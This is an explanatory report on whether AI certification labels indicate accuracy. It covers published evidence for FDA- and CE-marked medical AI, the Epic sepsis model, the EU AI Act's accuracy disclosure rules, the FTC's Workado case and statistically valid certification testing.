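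Erlei and colleagues didn't test a certification label, so their experiment can't show how people would have used one. But a label that good and bad systems obtain equally often would have been no more useful than the names. If good systems obtained the label more often, it would have worked somewhat like the accuracy figure, as long as participants knew how to interpret it. Participants knew how often bad systems showed a high accuracy figure, but buyers of certified AI don't know how often bad systems obtain a label.

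### Are careful companies careful about everything?

The best argument for inferring accuracy from a label is that a company that is careful about security and privacy is probably careful about its product too. Security and privacy require competent engineers, proper records and managers who insist on checks, all of which also help make a system accurate. Careless companies may not apply for a label, and if they do, an auditor may tell them to fix their procedures first.

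Research on management-system certificates gives some support for inferring accuracy from a label that does not cover it. According to Cihon and colleagues, companies certified under the environmental management standard ISO 14001 were more likely to have good environmental practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. Other researchers found similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality management. Some studies also found that companies with higher revenues put the criteria into practice more thoroughly because they could afford to. Such companies can presumably afford more testing too, so a label might indicate accuracy simply because it indicates that the company has money.

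However, the environmental studies compared a certificate with the quality it was about. They didn't test whether certified companies also made better products, an inference like the one from a privacy label to accuracy. Edelman's study did test this kind of inference, and for TRUSTe the result was the opposite of what the argument predicts.

The inference is more reasonable when the label is hard to get. A scheme in which companies describe their own practices will hardly deter careless ones. The Digital Trust Label is more demanding because it requires an outside audit. Some of its criteria could also improve accuracy indirectly. A company that has to measure its errors, answer complaints and let customers ask for a human review has several ways to discover that its system is performing badly. Companies don't have to do much about the problems they find, but some will.

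The argument is also weaker for AI than for web privacy. A company can encrypt its data and answer every complaint by following well-known procedures. But how well a system predicts who will repay a loan also depends on how predictable borrowers are and whether the right data exist, so even a very careful company may end up with a mediocre system.

Researchers would need to test certified and uncertified AI systems on the same task and cases to settle the question. Neither the trust experiments discussed here nor the descriptions of the certification schemes include such a comparison. Certifiers that test performance could provide half of the comparison by publishing their clients' results without names, but the comparison would also need results for companies that never applied.

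Until someone compares the accuracy of labelled and unlabelled systems, a privacy or security label gives a buyer no good reason to raise her estimate of a system's accuracy much. She can reasonably expect a labelled system to have better encryption or a proper complaints process. To judge accuracy, she would do better to ask the company for its figures and how it measured them. If the label requires the company to assess accuracy and the company refuses to answer, she should lower her estimate.

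## What does medical AI show about approval without published accuracy data?

Most AI products that help diagnose patients need an official mark before a company can sell them. Since 2021, several research teams have counted how many marked products have public evidence of their performance. They found evidence for between a third and two-thirds of the products, depending on the year and on what they accepted as evidence.

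### What clearance and CE marking establish

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer doesn't always have to test the new device on patients, and the older device may be one that its maker voluntarily recalled. Only 24 devices went through the FDA's two stricter procedures.

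A hospital that buys a cleared program for finding lung tumours knows that the FDA considered the program comparable to an older product. Unless someone has published test results, the hospital doesn't know how many tumours either product misses.

A European CE mark means that a product meets the EU's legal requirements. For medical AI, these include clinical evidence and continued monitoring, but the public can't see the data, according to Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Even basic information can be hard to find. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 certified products in one of the EU's higher risk classes. One of them, CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, had been on the market since 2014 but had no entry in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices.

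A product without a published study may still be accurate, and a regulator may have seen the proof. A CE mark on a diagnostic program is therefore better evidence of accuracy than a privacy label would be. But the mark can't help a doctor choose between two such programs, because both need it to be on sale.

### How many products have published evidence?

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues made the first count for Europe in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), searching for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked products from 54 companies. Antonissen and colleagues later updated the search. For the United States, a 2024 *Nature Medicine* article by University of North Carolina researchers, reported by MedTech Dive, examined whether devices had clinical validation, meaning tests with patients or patient data. Windecker and colleagues used the summaries on the FDA's website. The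 Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes a more recent analysis of whether the devices had been tested to see if they made patients healthier.

| Review | Products | What counted as evidence | Products with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | 100 CE-marked radiology products, 2020 | At least one peer-reviewed paper | 36 (36%) |
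| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 CE-marked radiology products, March 2023 | At least one peer-reviewed paper | About 114 (66%) |
| North Carolina study, reported by MedTech Dive | 521 devices authorised by the FDA, 1995–2022 | Clinical validation data | 295 (57%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 devices on the FDA's list, August 2024 | A clinical performance study reported on the FDA's website | 505 (56%) |
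| Analysis reported by The Medical Republic | 1,357 devices on the FDA's list, December 2025 | A test of whether patients' health improved | 3 (0.2%) |

The share of European products with a published paper rose a great deal in three years, partly because products gain papers as they get older. Of the 85 products in both European reviews, 39% had a paper in 2020 and 81% in 2023. Judging from the rounded percentages, only about half of the 88 newer products had one. Much of the published evidence therefore appears after a product has its mark, and the first hospitals to buy it must do so without that evidence.

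A single paper was enough for a product to count, whatever the paper's aim or result. Some papers only showed that the software could be used in a clinic, or that it gave the same answer twice. Antonissen and colleagues sorted the papers by what they had tested, from technical feasibility up to costs for society. Only 31% of the products had a paper showing how the software affected doctors' work, such as their diagnoses, or how it affected patients or costs. Manufacturers had no part in 45% of the newly added papers, a slightly smaller share than in the earlier review.

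The North Carolina figure of 43% of devices without validation data overestimates the share of diagnostic tools that lack it. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, pointed out in a news article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024) that radiology products made up more than half of the devices without validation. Most of these help to store and send images, and Shah doubted that such functions need testing on new patients.

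According to the FDA's summaries, 218 of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined had no clinical performance study. The summaries for another 180 didn't mention whether there had been one. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, only 183 had a published sensitivity, the share of sick patients a device detects, and 176 had a published specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Some devices can't have either figure because they outline an organ or sharpen an image rather than detect a disease. But the summaries also omitted the basic design of half the studies, such as whether the researchers had used old records or followed new patients.

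Most of the published figures were good, often above 80%. This may mean that cleared devices usually perform well, or that companies with good results are more likely to publish them, as economic theories of disclosure would predict. We can't tell which from the summaries, because they contain no results for devices whose companies didn't publish any.

The last row of the table is about benefit to patients, which is a much stricter standard than accuracy. A program can detect tumours correctly without helping anyone, for example if doctors would have found the same tumours a day later. Only three devices had been tested for a benefit to patients, but this does not mean that the accuracy of the other 1,354 is unknown.

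### Are devices without published evidence recalled more often?

If published evidence mattered for quality, devices without it should have more problems after approval. Two studies tested this by looking at recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or takes it off the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 recalls. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

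Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, of which 43 had been recalled. Recalls affected 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical study and 7.8% of those that had none, but the difference shrank once the researchers took other characteristics into account. For devices whose summaries didn't mention a study, the estimated risk of recall was 39% higher than for devices with one, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an increased likelihood because they had set a lenient standard, which counted any result with at least an 80% probability of being a real increase.

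Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with a machine, but only 2% of those that were purely software. A scanner can overheat or break however accurate its AI is. Ren and colleagues allowed for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not.

Recalls are also an imperfect sign of inaccuracy, because someone has to notice the errors and report them. A program that misses one tumour in five may stay on the market for years if nobody compares its results with later diagnoses. So the recall studies give some reason to worry about devices without published evidence, but they don't show that such devices are less accurate.

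### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. This case involves an accuracy figure from Epic itself rather than a certification mark, and it shows that things can go wrong even when a buyer gets a figure.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in their own hospital, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Hundreds of hospitals and health systems were already using the model. Its fact sheet gave a result of 76% to 83%, but the researchers measured 63%, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

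These percentages measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, not the share of patients it judged correctly. A result of 63% means that if you randomly pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gives the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%. How many of the model's alarms are false also depends on other things, such as how rare sepsis is.

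One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on hospital billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores that the model produced after a doctor had already intervened. This is reasonable, since a warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient for sepsis, but it makes the test harder because patients are easier to recognise once treatment has begun.

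Neither figure would have applied to every hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse in hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses among their patients. A cancer centre that trusted the fact sheet would have been especially likely to overestimate the model's accuracy. By that time, more than half of American hospitals were using the model.

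Outside tests of Epic's models have since become more common. Researchers at the health system Northwell Health collected 22 of them, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget. They wrote that the tools were widely used but that nobody had systematically evaluated their performance in practice before. The Michigan result comes from hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, so a hospital can't use it to judge how well its current version performs.

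### A certification rule that required performance data

For almost two years, a certification programme for health-record software has given American hospitals a right to the kind of information that could have exposed the problem with the Epic figure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs the programme. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

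Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes" of the tool, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. They include who funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The card set no minimum level of performance, but a hospital could use it to find out that a tool was mediocre, or that its developer had defined sepsis by billing codes.

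ONC is now abolishing the requirement. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, revise seven and "fully remove" the model card. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still removes the model card. Developers will also no longer have to show certifiers how they manage the risks of their predictive tools, including a decline in performance over time, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, confirms in its review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, that these changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

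The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety should be handled by the FDA and under the federal nondiscrimination regulation. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, though most of the criteria it removes are unrelated to AI.

The point about clinicians is a serious objection to printing performance figures on a label, since figures that nobody reads can't correct anyone's trust. However, a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some replied that bedside doctors were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams use the information before a tool reaches any doctor. The argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many predictive tools in health records fall outside its review of medical devices.

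From the end of December, hospitals will therefore learn less from the certificate than they do now. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) describes certification as a sign that the technology is "secure and functional". A buyer could easily take "functional" to cover the sepsis warnings. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may have little power to insist.

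They can also measure performance themselves by recording how often staff overrule a tool. For example, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after people reviewed them. The reviewers thus reversed more than half of the cases in which the AI had withheld approval. These reversals were not necessarily all AI mistakes, since the AI may have passed doubtful cases to a person to decide. The figures became public only because Medicare had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

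### Certifying the hospital

Another certificate is meant to show that a hospital handles AI responsibly. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that sets standards for American hospitals, announced in June 2025 that it would develop a certification programme with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring AI guidance to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. The two organisations published joint guidance that September, and the certification followed in 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

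The programme covers how a hospital governs and monitors the AI it uses, which makes it similar to a management-system certificate. It doesn't evaluate or certify individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026).

But a hospital is in a better position than most certified organisations to find out whether its tools work, because it usually learns what was wrong with a patient. If certification makes a hospital compare a model's warnings with its patients' diagnoses, it may discover a bad tool and switch it off. The comparison would also give the hospital performance evidence from its own patients, which is more useful to it than a developer's average. How much the certificate is worth depends on whether the assessors ask to see such results or accept a plan for collecting them.

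In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, became the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. The group says assessors trace every AI tool as they would in an ordinary hospital inspection (Digital Health Insights, *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026). That sounds more thorough than a check of written policies.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) describes the certificate fairly, as a signal that safeguards, monitoring, training and clear responsibilities are in place. But in the next paragraph, the chief executive talks about AI's potential to detect diseases earlier. A patient who reads both might conclude that the Joint Commission had checked how well the health system's AI detects diseases.

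### Does the mark itself make people trust medical AI?

The Joint Commission lists "increased trust" among the benefits of following its guidance. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a summary for doctors of a study of almost 1,400 FDA-authorised devices, states that most clinicians take a regulatory credential as a sign of rigorous evaluation. This is plausible, but epocrates presents it as an observation, not a finding. The reviews of published evidence and the recall studies also did not measure how much doctors or patients trusted a product. They used papers, summaries and databases.

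The experiments on voluntary labels suggest that FDA clearance could considerably increase doctors' trust in an AI program, since seals raised trust among people who trusted the issuer, and many doctors presumably trust the FDA. But doctors may hardly notice the clearance, because they know that every device they can lawfully buy has been through some official procedure. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same patient cases and the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and telling only half of them that the FDA had cleared the program. If that half followed more of the wrong advice, knowing about the clearance would have caused over-reliance.

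## What does the law require developers to measure and disclose about accuracy?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require the makers of some AI systems to measure accuracy and tell their customers the result. Many of these figures should also end up in a public database. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the FTC takes action against companies that advertise false accuracy figures, but federal consumer law doesn't generally require companies to publish how accurate their systems are.

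### Which systems have to declare their accuracy

The Act's accuracy rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and toys.

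Of the scenarios in the Swiss survey, medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval would generally be high-risk, while music recommendations, route planning and price comparison would not. The rules also don't cover most customer-service chatbots, so a company that sells one can display a certification label, and these rules don't require it to measure how often the chatbot is right.

Under the Act, a provider is a company that sells an AI system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. If a bank buys software to predict who will repay a loan, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

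*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to give the accuracy that the provider found in its tests and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If the provider knows that the loan software is less accurate for self-employed people, the bank should learn this from the instructions. A similar rule would have helped the hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model, which did worse where more patients had cancer. However, the provider has to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

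The provider also chooses the metrics, so a true figure can still make the system look better than it is. Because most borrowers repay, a system could have high overall accuracy and still miss many defaults. The bank would need to know how many defaults the software catches, but a provider could leave that out unless the requirement for "appropriate" accuracy covers it.

The provider has to justify its choice of metrics in a separate technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file also contains signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The file is meant for authorities and outside assessors, so a bank that wants the test reports will have to ask for them in its contract.

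### How accurate is "appropriate"?

The Act does not specify a percentage for accuracy. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

On this reading, the minimum depends partly on what other systems can do. If comparable loan software is right 95% of the time on similar borrowers, a provider would find it hard to defend 65%. If nobody can predict an outcome correctly more than 65% of the time, the same figure might be acceptable. But a system that matches the state of the art might still be too inaccurate to be useful, in which case nobody should use AI for that purpose. Regulators and courts will have to decide such cases.

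Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are supposed to make the requirements more concrete. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A provider that can't use a harmonised standard has to describe its own solution in the technical file.

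The standards may also specify how to measure accuracy without specifying how accurate a system must be. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't mention minimum scores.

### Who checks the system

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to check their own systems, a procedure called "internal control", for every use in Annex III except biometrics. The company that makes the loan software therefore decides whether 65% is appropriate, although an authority may later disagree. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses.

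A biometric system needs an outside assessment unless its provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Where neither exists, the outside assessment is mandatory. The delay in the standards therefore leads to more outside scrutiny of face recognition, at least for a time.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Accuracy in the public EU database? | Rules apply from |
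| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, credit scoring, education, courts | The provider | Yes, in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics outside policing and migration | An outside body, or the provider if it fully applied the standards | Yes, in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics for police and border authorities | As above, but a public authority acts as the outside body | No | 2 December 2027 |
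| Other AI for policing, migration and asylum | The provider | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, such as water supply | The provider | No, registered nationally | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | Depends on the law for that product | No | 2 August 2028 |

Software that helps police assess suspects has the weakest checks in the table. Only its provider assesses it, and the public can't see the accuracy figure.

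According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside assessor, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality management and technical file, and can get full access to the training and test data. It may ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. An assessor convinced by the provider's reports may therefore never run the system. In this respect, the legal assessment can be less thorough than the British BSI's voluntary performance check.

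The first assessors received accreditation in March 2026. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported that DEKRA, a German testing company, had announced it was the first. On 24 March the British BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation". The Dutch accreditation council granted both, and each covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or categorise them by physical traits.

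Under the European Union's rules, an accredited body may carry out these assessments only after a national authority has designated it. A DEKRA executive said that makers of biometric systems could be confident their products "meet the bar for security, reliability, and digital trust". The law sets no fixed threshold for accuracy, so a buyer should still ask for the error rates.

### What the CE mark will mean

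High-risk AI systems will have to carry the CE mark. The Act defines the mark as the provider's indication that its system meets legal requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law. The mark is meant to let products move freely within the EU market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*.

On hiring software, the CE mark will usually mean that the provider, rather than an independent body, has judged the product accurate enough. On a face-recognition system, it may follow months of outside assessment. Buyers can tell the two apart by checking for the identification number of a notified body, the independent organization that assesses the product. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires this number to follow the mark if such a body was responsible for the assessment.

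The CE mark will be some evidence of accuracy even without a number, because the law requires providers to achieve appropriate accuracy and declare it.

### Who gets to see the figure

The bank receives the accuracy figure with the instructions for its loan software, but the loan officer might not see it. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. This is one of the few parts of the law that directly address over-trust. That duty would be hard to meet without showing the officer the error rates, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to do so.

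The loan applicant has fewer rights. The bank must tell her that it is using a high-risk AI system, and if the bank refuses her, she can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. Neither the notice nor the explanation has to include the system's accuracy.

The EU database may give the public access to a high-risk AI system's accuracy figure. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a provider to register its high-risk system and submit the electronic instructions for use, which contain the figure. The provider must also submit its declaration that the system complies and, if a notified body was involved, a copy of the certificate. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be user-friendly and machine-readable.

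However, the applicant has to know which system the bank uses to look up the figure. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but a private bank doesn't have to, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database confirm. Someone refused a public benefit could therefore find the system in the database more easily than someone refused a loan.

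The database could help researchers more than applicants. Researchers could collect the declared figures for all registered hiring systems and compare the systems that carry a voluntary label with the ones that don't, which nobody has been able to do. The comparison would be rough, because each provider tests its system on its own cases and chooses its own metrics.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section that the public can't see. The European Commission's *Article 49* gives access only to the Commission and certain national authorities. The entries leave out the instructions for use, so even these officials would have to look elsewhere for the accuracy figure. Publishing an overall rate of false matches would hardly help criminals, though a detailed description of how a system fails might.

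Providers who conclude that their system poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the Annex III list, will register much less information. They must describe the system and name the exemption they are using, but they don't have to submit instructions or an accuracy figure. Until the 2026 amendment, they also had to summarise their reasons.

AI in medical devices and other regulated products is missing from this database because only systems listed in Annex III have to register. Hospitals will get a diagnostic program's accuracy figure in its instructions, but the Act won't require the provider to show it to patients.

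### The new timetable

The amendment moved the start date of the high-risk rules for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The article that creates the database has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, but providers don't yet have to produce the instructions that would contain the accuracy figures.

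Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a company lawfully puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling it without declaring its accuracy until it significantly changes the design. Most software changes often, so many exemptions won't last. But a company with a mediocre system would have a reason to delay a major improvement, because the improved version would have to meet all the rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

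In the US, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because these laws are meant to prevent disasters, a developer could comply with all three without publishing how often its model answers tax questions correctly.

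### When a company advertises a false figure

US consumer law doesn't generally require an accuracy figure, but a company that advertises one needs evidence for it. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent tests found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

Much of the problem concerned the kinds of text the detector could handle. Workado said it had developed the program with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. The company had advertised its accuracy figure for "all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. Even if a detector were right 98% of the time on student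 essays, a newspaper editor could infer little from that about its accuracy on news articles.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep this evidence, notify customers and send compliance reports to the FTC.

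It is not yet clear how much evidence a company needs to support an accuracy claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says companies will probably need to provide information about how they trained and tested the model. The uncertainty could make an honest company reluctant to publish a figure. Workado can comply with the ban on unsupported claims by making no accuracy claims. A competitor that has never advertised a figure could sell an equally poor detector with a security label on its website, and the case gives the FTC no obvious ground to object.

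### Can a truthful label be misleading?

EU law bans some uses of labels outright. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company may not show consumers a trust mark without authorisation, or falsely claim that a public or private body has approved its product. EU product law also makes the CE mark the only marking that attests compliance with the rules that require it, and prohibits other marks likely to mislead people about what the CE mark means. A private "AI Act approved" seal could therefore be illegal even if an auditor had checked the system carefully.

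A harder case is when a company truthfully describes a security label it has earned, but customers take the label to mean that the system is accurate. No ruling appears to settle this for AI labels, so what follows is an argument about how the law could apply.

Under the 2005 directive, a factually correct claim can still be unlawful if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics, such as the results to expect from it, and the deception is likely to affect what the consumer decides. Leaving out important information can be unlawful for similar reasons. In the United States, the FTC likewise asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

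In its Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental advertising, the FTC warns that a seal that doesn't convey what it is based on probably suggests a general environmental benefit. The FTC advises against such seals because companies are very unlikely to be able to prove so broad a claim. By analogy, a mark that reads only "Trustworthy AI" may suggest that the system is good in general, including at its task. This is much less likely with a mark that reads "Security and data protection audited".

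The words around the mark also matter. If a company printed its security label beside the sentence "Decisions you can rely on", a consumer could reasonably connect the label with that claim, and a court might find the whole presentation misleading. The case would be stronger if the company's own tests had shown that the system was often wrong.

A company isn't responsible for every mistaken inference that consumers draw from a certification label. EU courts assume that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, and they might expect such a person to read a short explanation of what the label covers. The existing experiments would also be weak evidence in court, since their results conflict on whether labels raise trust.

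The directive also protects only consumers. A bank that buys loan software because of a misleading label would have to rely on contract law or the separate rules on misleading advertising between businesses. A bank can demand accuracy figures before it signs more easily than a consumer can, and a court may expect it to have done so.

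## How can a certification scheme test performance?

A certifier can test an AI system by running it on cases its developer has never seen and comparing its score with a preset minimum. The statistics are fairly simple, but finding enough suitable cases is harder.

TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners call their version of this approach "functional trustworthiness". Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, proposed it while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They objected that the draft law demanded a great deal of documentation but set no level of quality that anyone could test. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain how TÜV AUSTRIA applies the idea in its Trusted AI certificate. The procedure comes down to six steps:

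1. Define the application domain, meaning the users, inputs and conditions the certificate will cover.
2. Choose measures that reflect what each type of error costs.
3. Set a minimum performance requirement for each measure.
4. Draw test cases from the application domain, independently of the developer.
5. Run the system on these cases and count its errors.
6. Grant the certificate only if the result is too good to be put down to luck.

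The first three steps have to come before the test, because a company that has already seen the results can choose a measure and a minimum that its system happens to meet.

### Which cases count?

TÜV AUSTRIA asks for a definition of the application domain that covers the conditions of use, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as the resolution of a photo) and the method for drawing test cases. An outsider should be able to repeat the test from this definition.

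Schweighofer and colleagues show why the third part matters with the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. Of the factory's parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. Suppose the system judges 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones. It scores 69% on a random sample of the factory's output and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who doesn't know how the tester drew the sample can't interpret either.

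The definition should also specify who will use the system. Nessler and colleagues give the example of a mushroom identifier, whose users may know nothing about mushrooms and eat whatever it labels safe. It needs a much stricter test than a program for botanists, who can check the answers.

A typical mistake that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found is training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it is meant for all of Europe. The certifier can ask for more data or limit the certificate to those three countries.

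For some uses, the tester can't get the correct answers for the whole application domain. A test on settled loans, for example, covers only the applicants the bank accepted, and the certificate should state that limit.

### Measures and minimums

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the people affected rarely consider all errors equally serious. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, system B approved 60 people who defaulted and refused 290 who would have repaid. Suppose a default costs the bank €10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it €1,000 in lost profit. System B's errors then cost €890,000. Approving everybody would cost €1 million, because 100 people would default. So the bank does better with system B, which is right 65% of the time, than by approving everybody, which is right 90% of the time.

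A certifier can consider the interests of both the lender and good borrowers by setting two minimums, one for the share of good borrowers the system approves and one for the share of defaulters it catches. System B approves 68% of the good borrowers, rejecting the other 290, and catches 40% of the defaulters. A single accuracy figure doesn't show either result, and Schweighofer and colleagues list relying on accuracy alone as a typical mistake.

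Under TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, the minimum performance for each system depends on its business purpose, the law and an analysis of what could go wrong, so there is no general pass mark. The white paper also ties the strictness of the test to the risk that "the developers of the AI system are willing to bear", although patients or borrowers often bear that risk. Two developers with different attitudes to risk could therefore get the same certificate for systems of different quality. To avoid this, a certifier could set one minimum for all systems with the same use, such as detecting diabetic eye disease.

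### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the minimum is 90% and a system gets 95% of its test cases right. Whether it should pass depends on how many cases there were, since a mediocre system can easily be lucky in a short test. The certifier therefore calculates a lower confidence bound. For a system that got k of n cases right, the bound at one-sided 95% confidence is the value of p that solves this equation:

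Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The left side is the probability that a system with true accuracy p gets at least k cases right. If the system's true accuracy were below the bound, it would get k or more cases right less than 5% of the time. The certifier grants the certificate if the bound is at least 90%.

| Correct answers | Score | Lower bound | Result | Chance of passing for a system with a true accuracy of 95% |
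| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 of 40 | 95% | 85.1% | Fails | 13% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89.8% | Fails | 44% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | just under 91.7% | Passes | 80% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.7% | Passes | over 99% |

A system tested on 40 cases has to get every one right to pass, while a system tested on 200 can make 12 mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues give a similar example in which a score of 94% fails with 100 cases and passes with 200.

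The last column shows that short tests are also unfair to good systems. A system that is right 95% of the time would usually fail the 40-case test, so its maker has a good reason to pay for a longer test.

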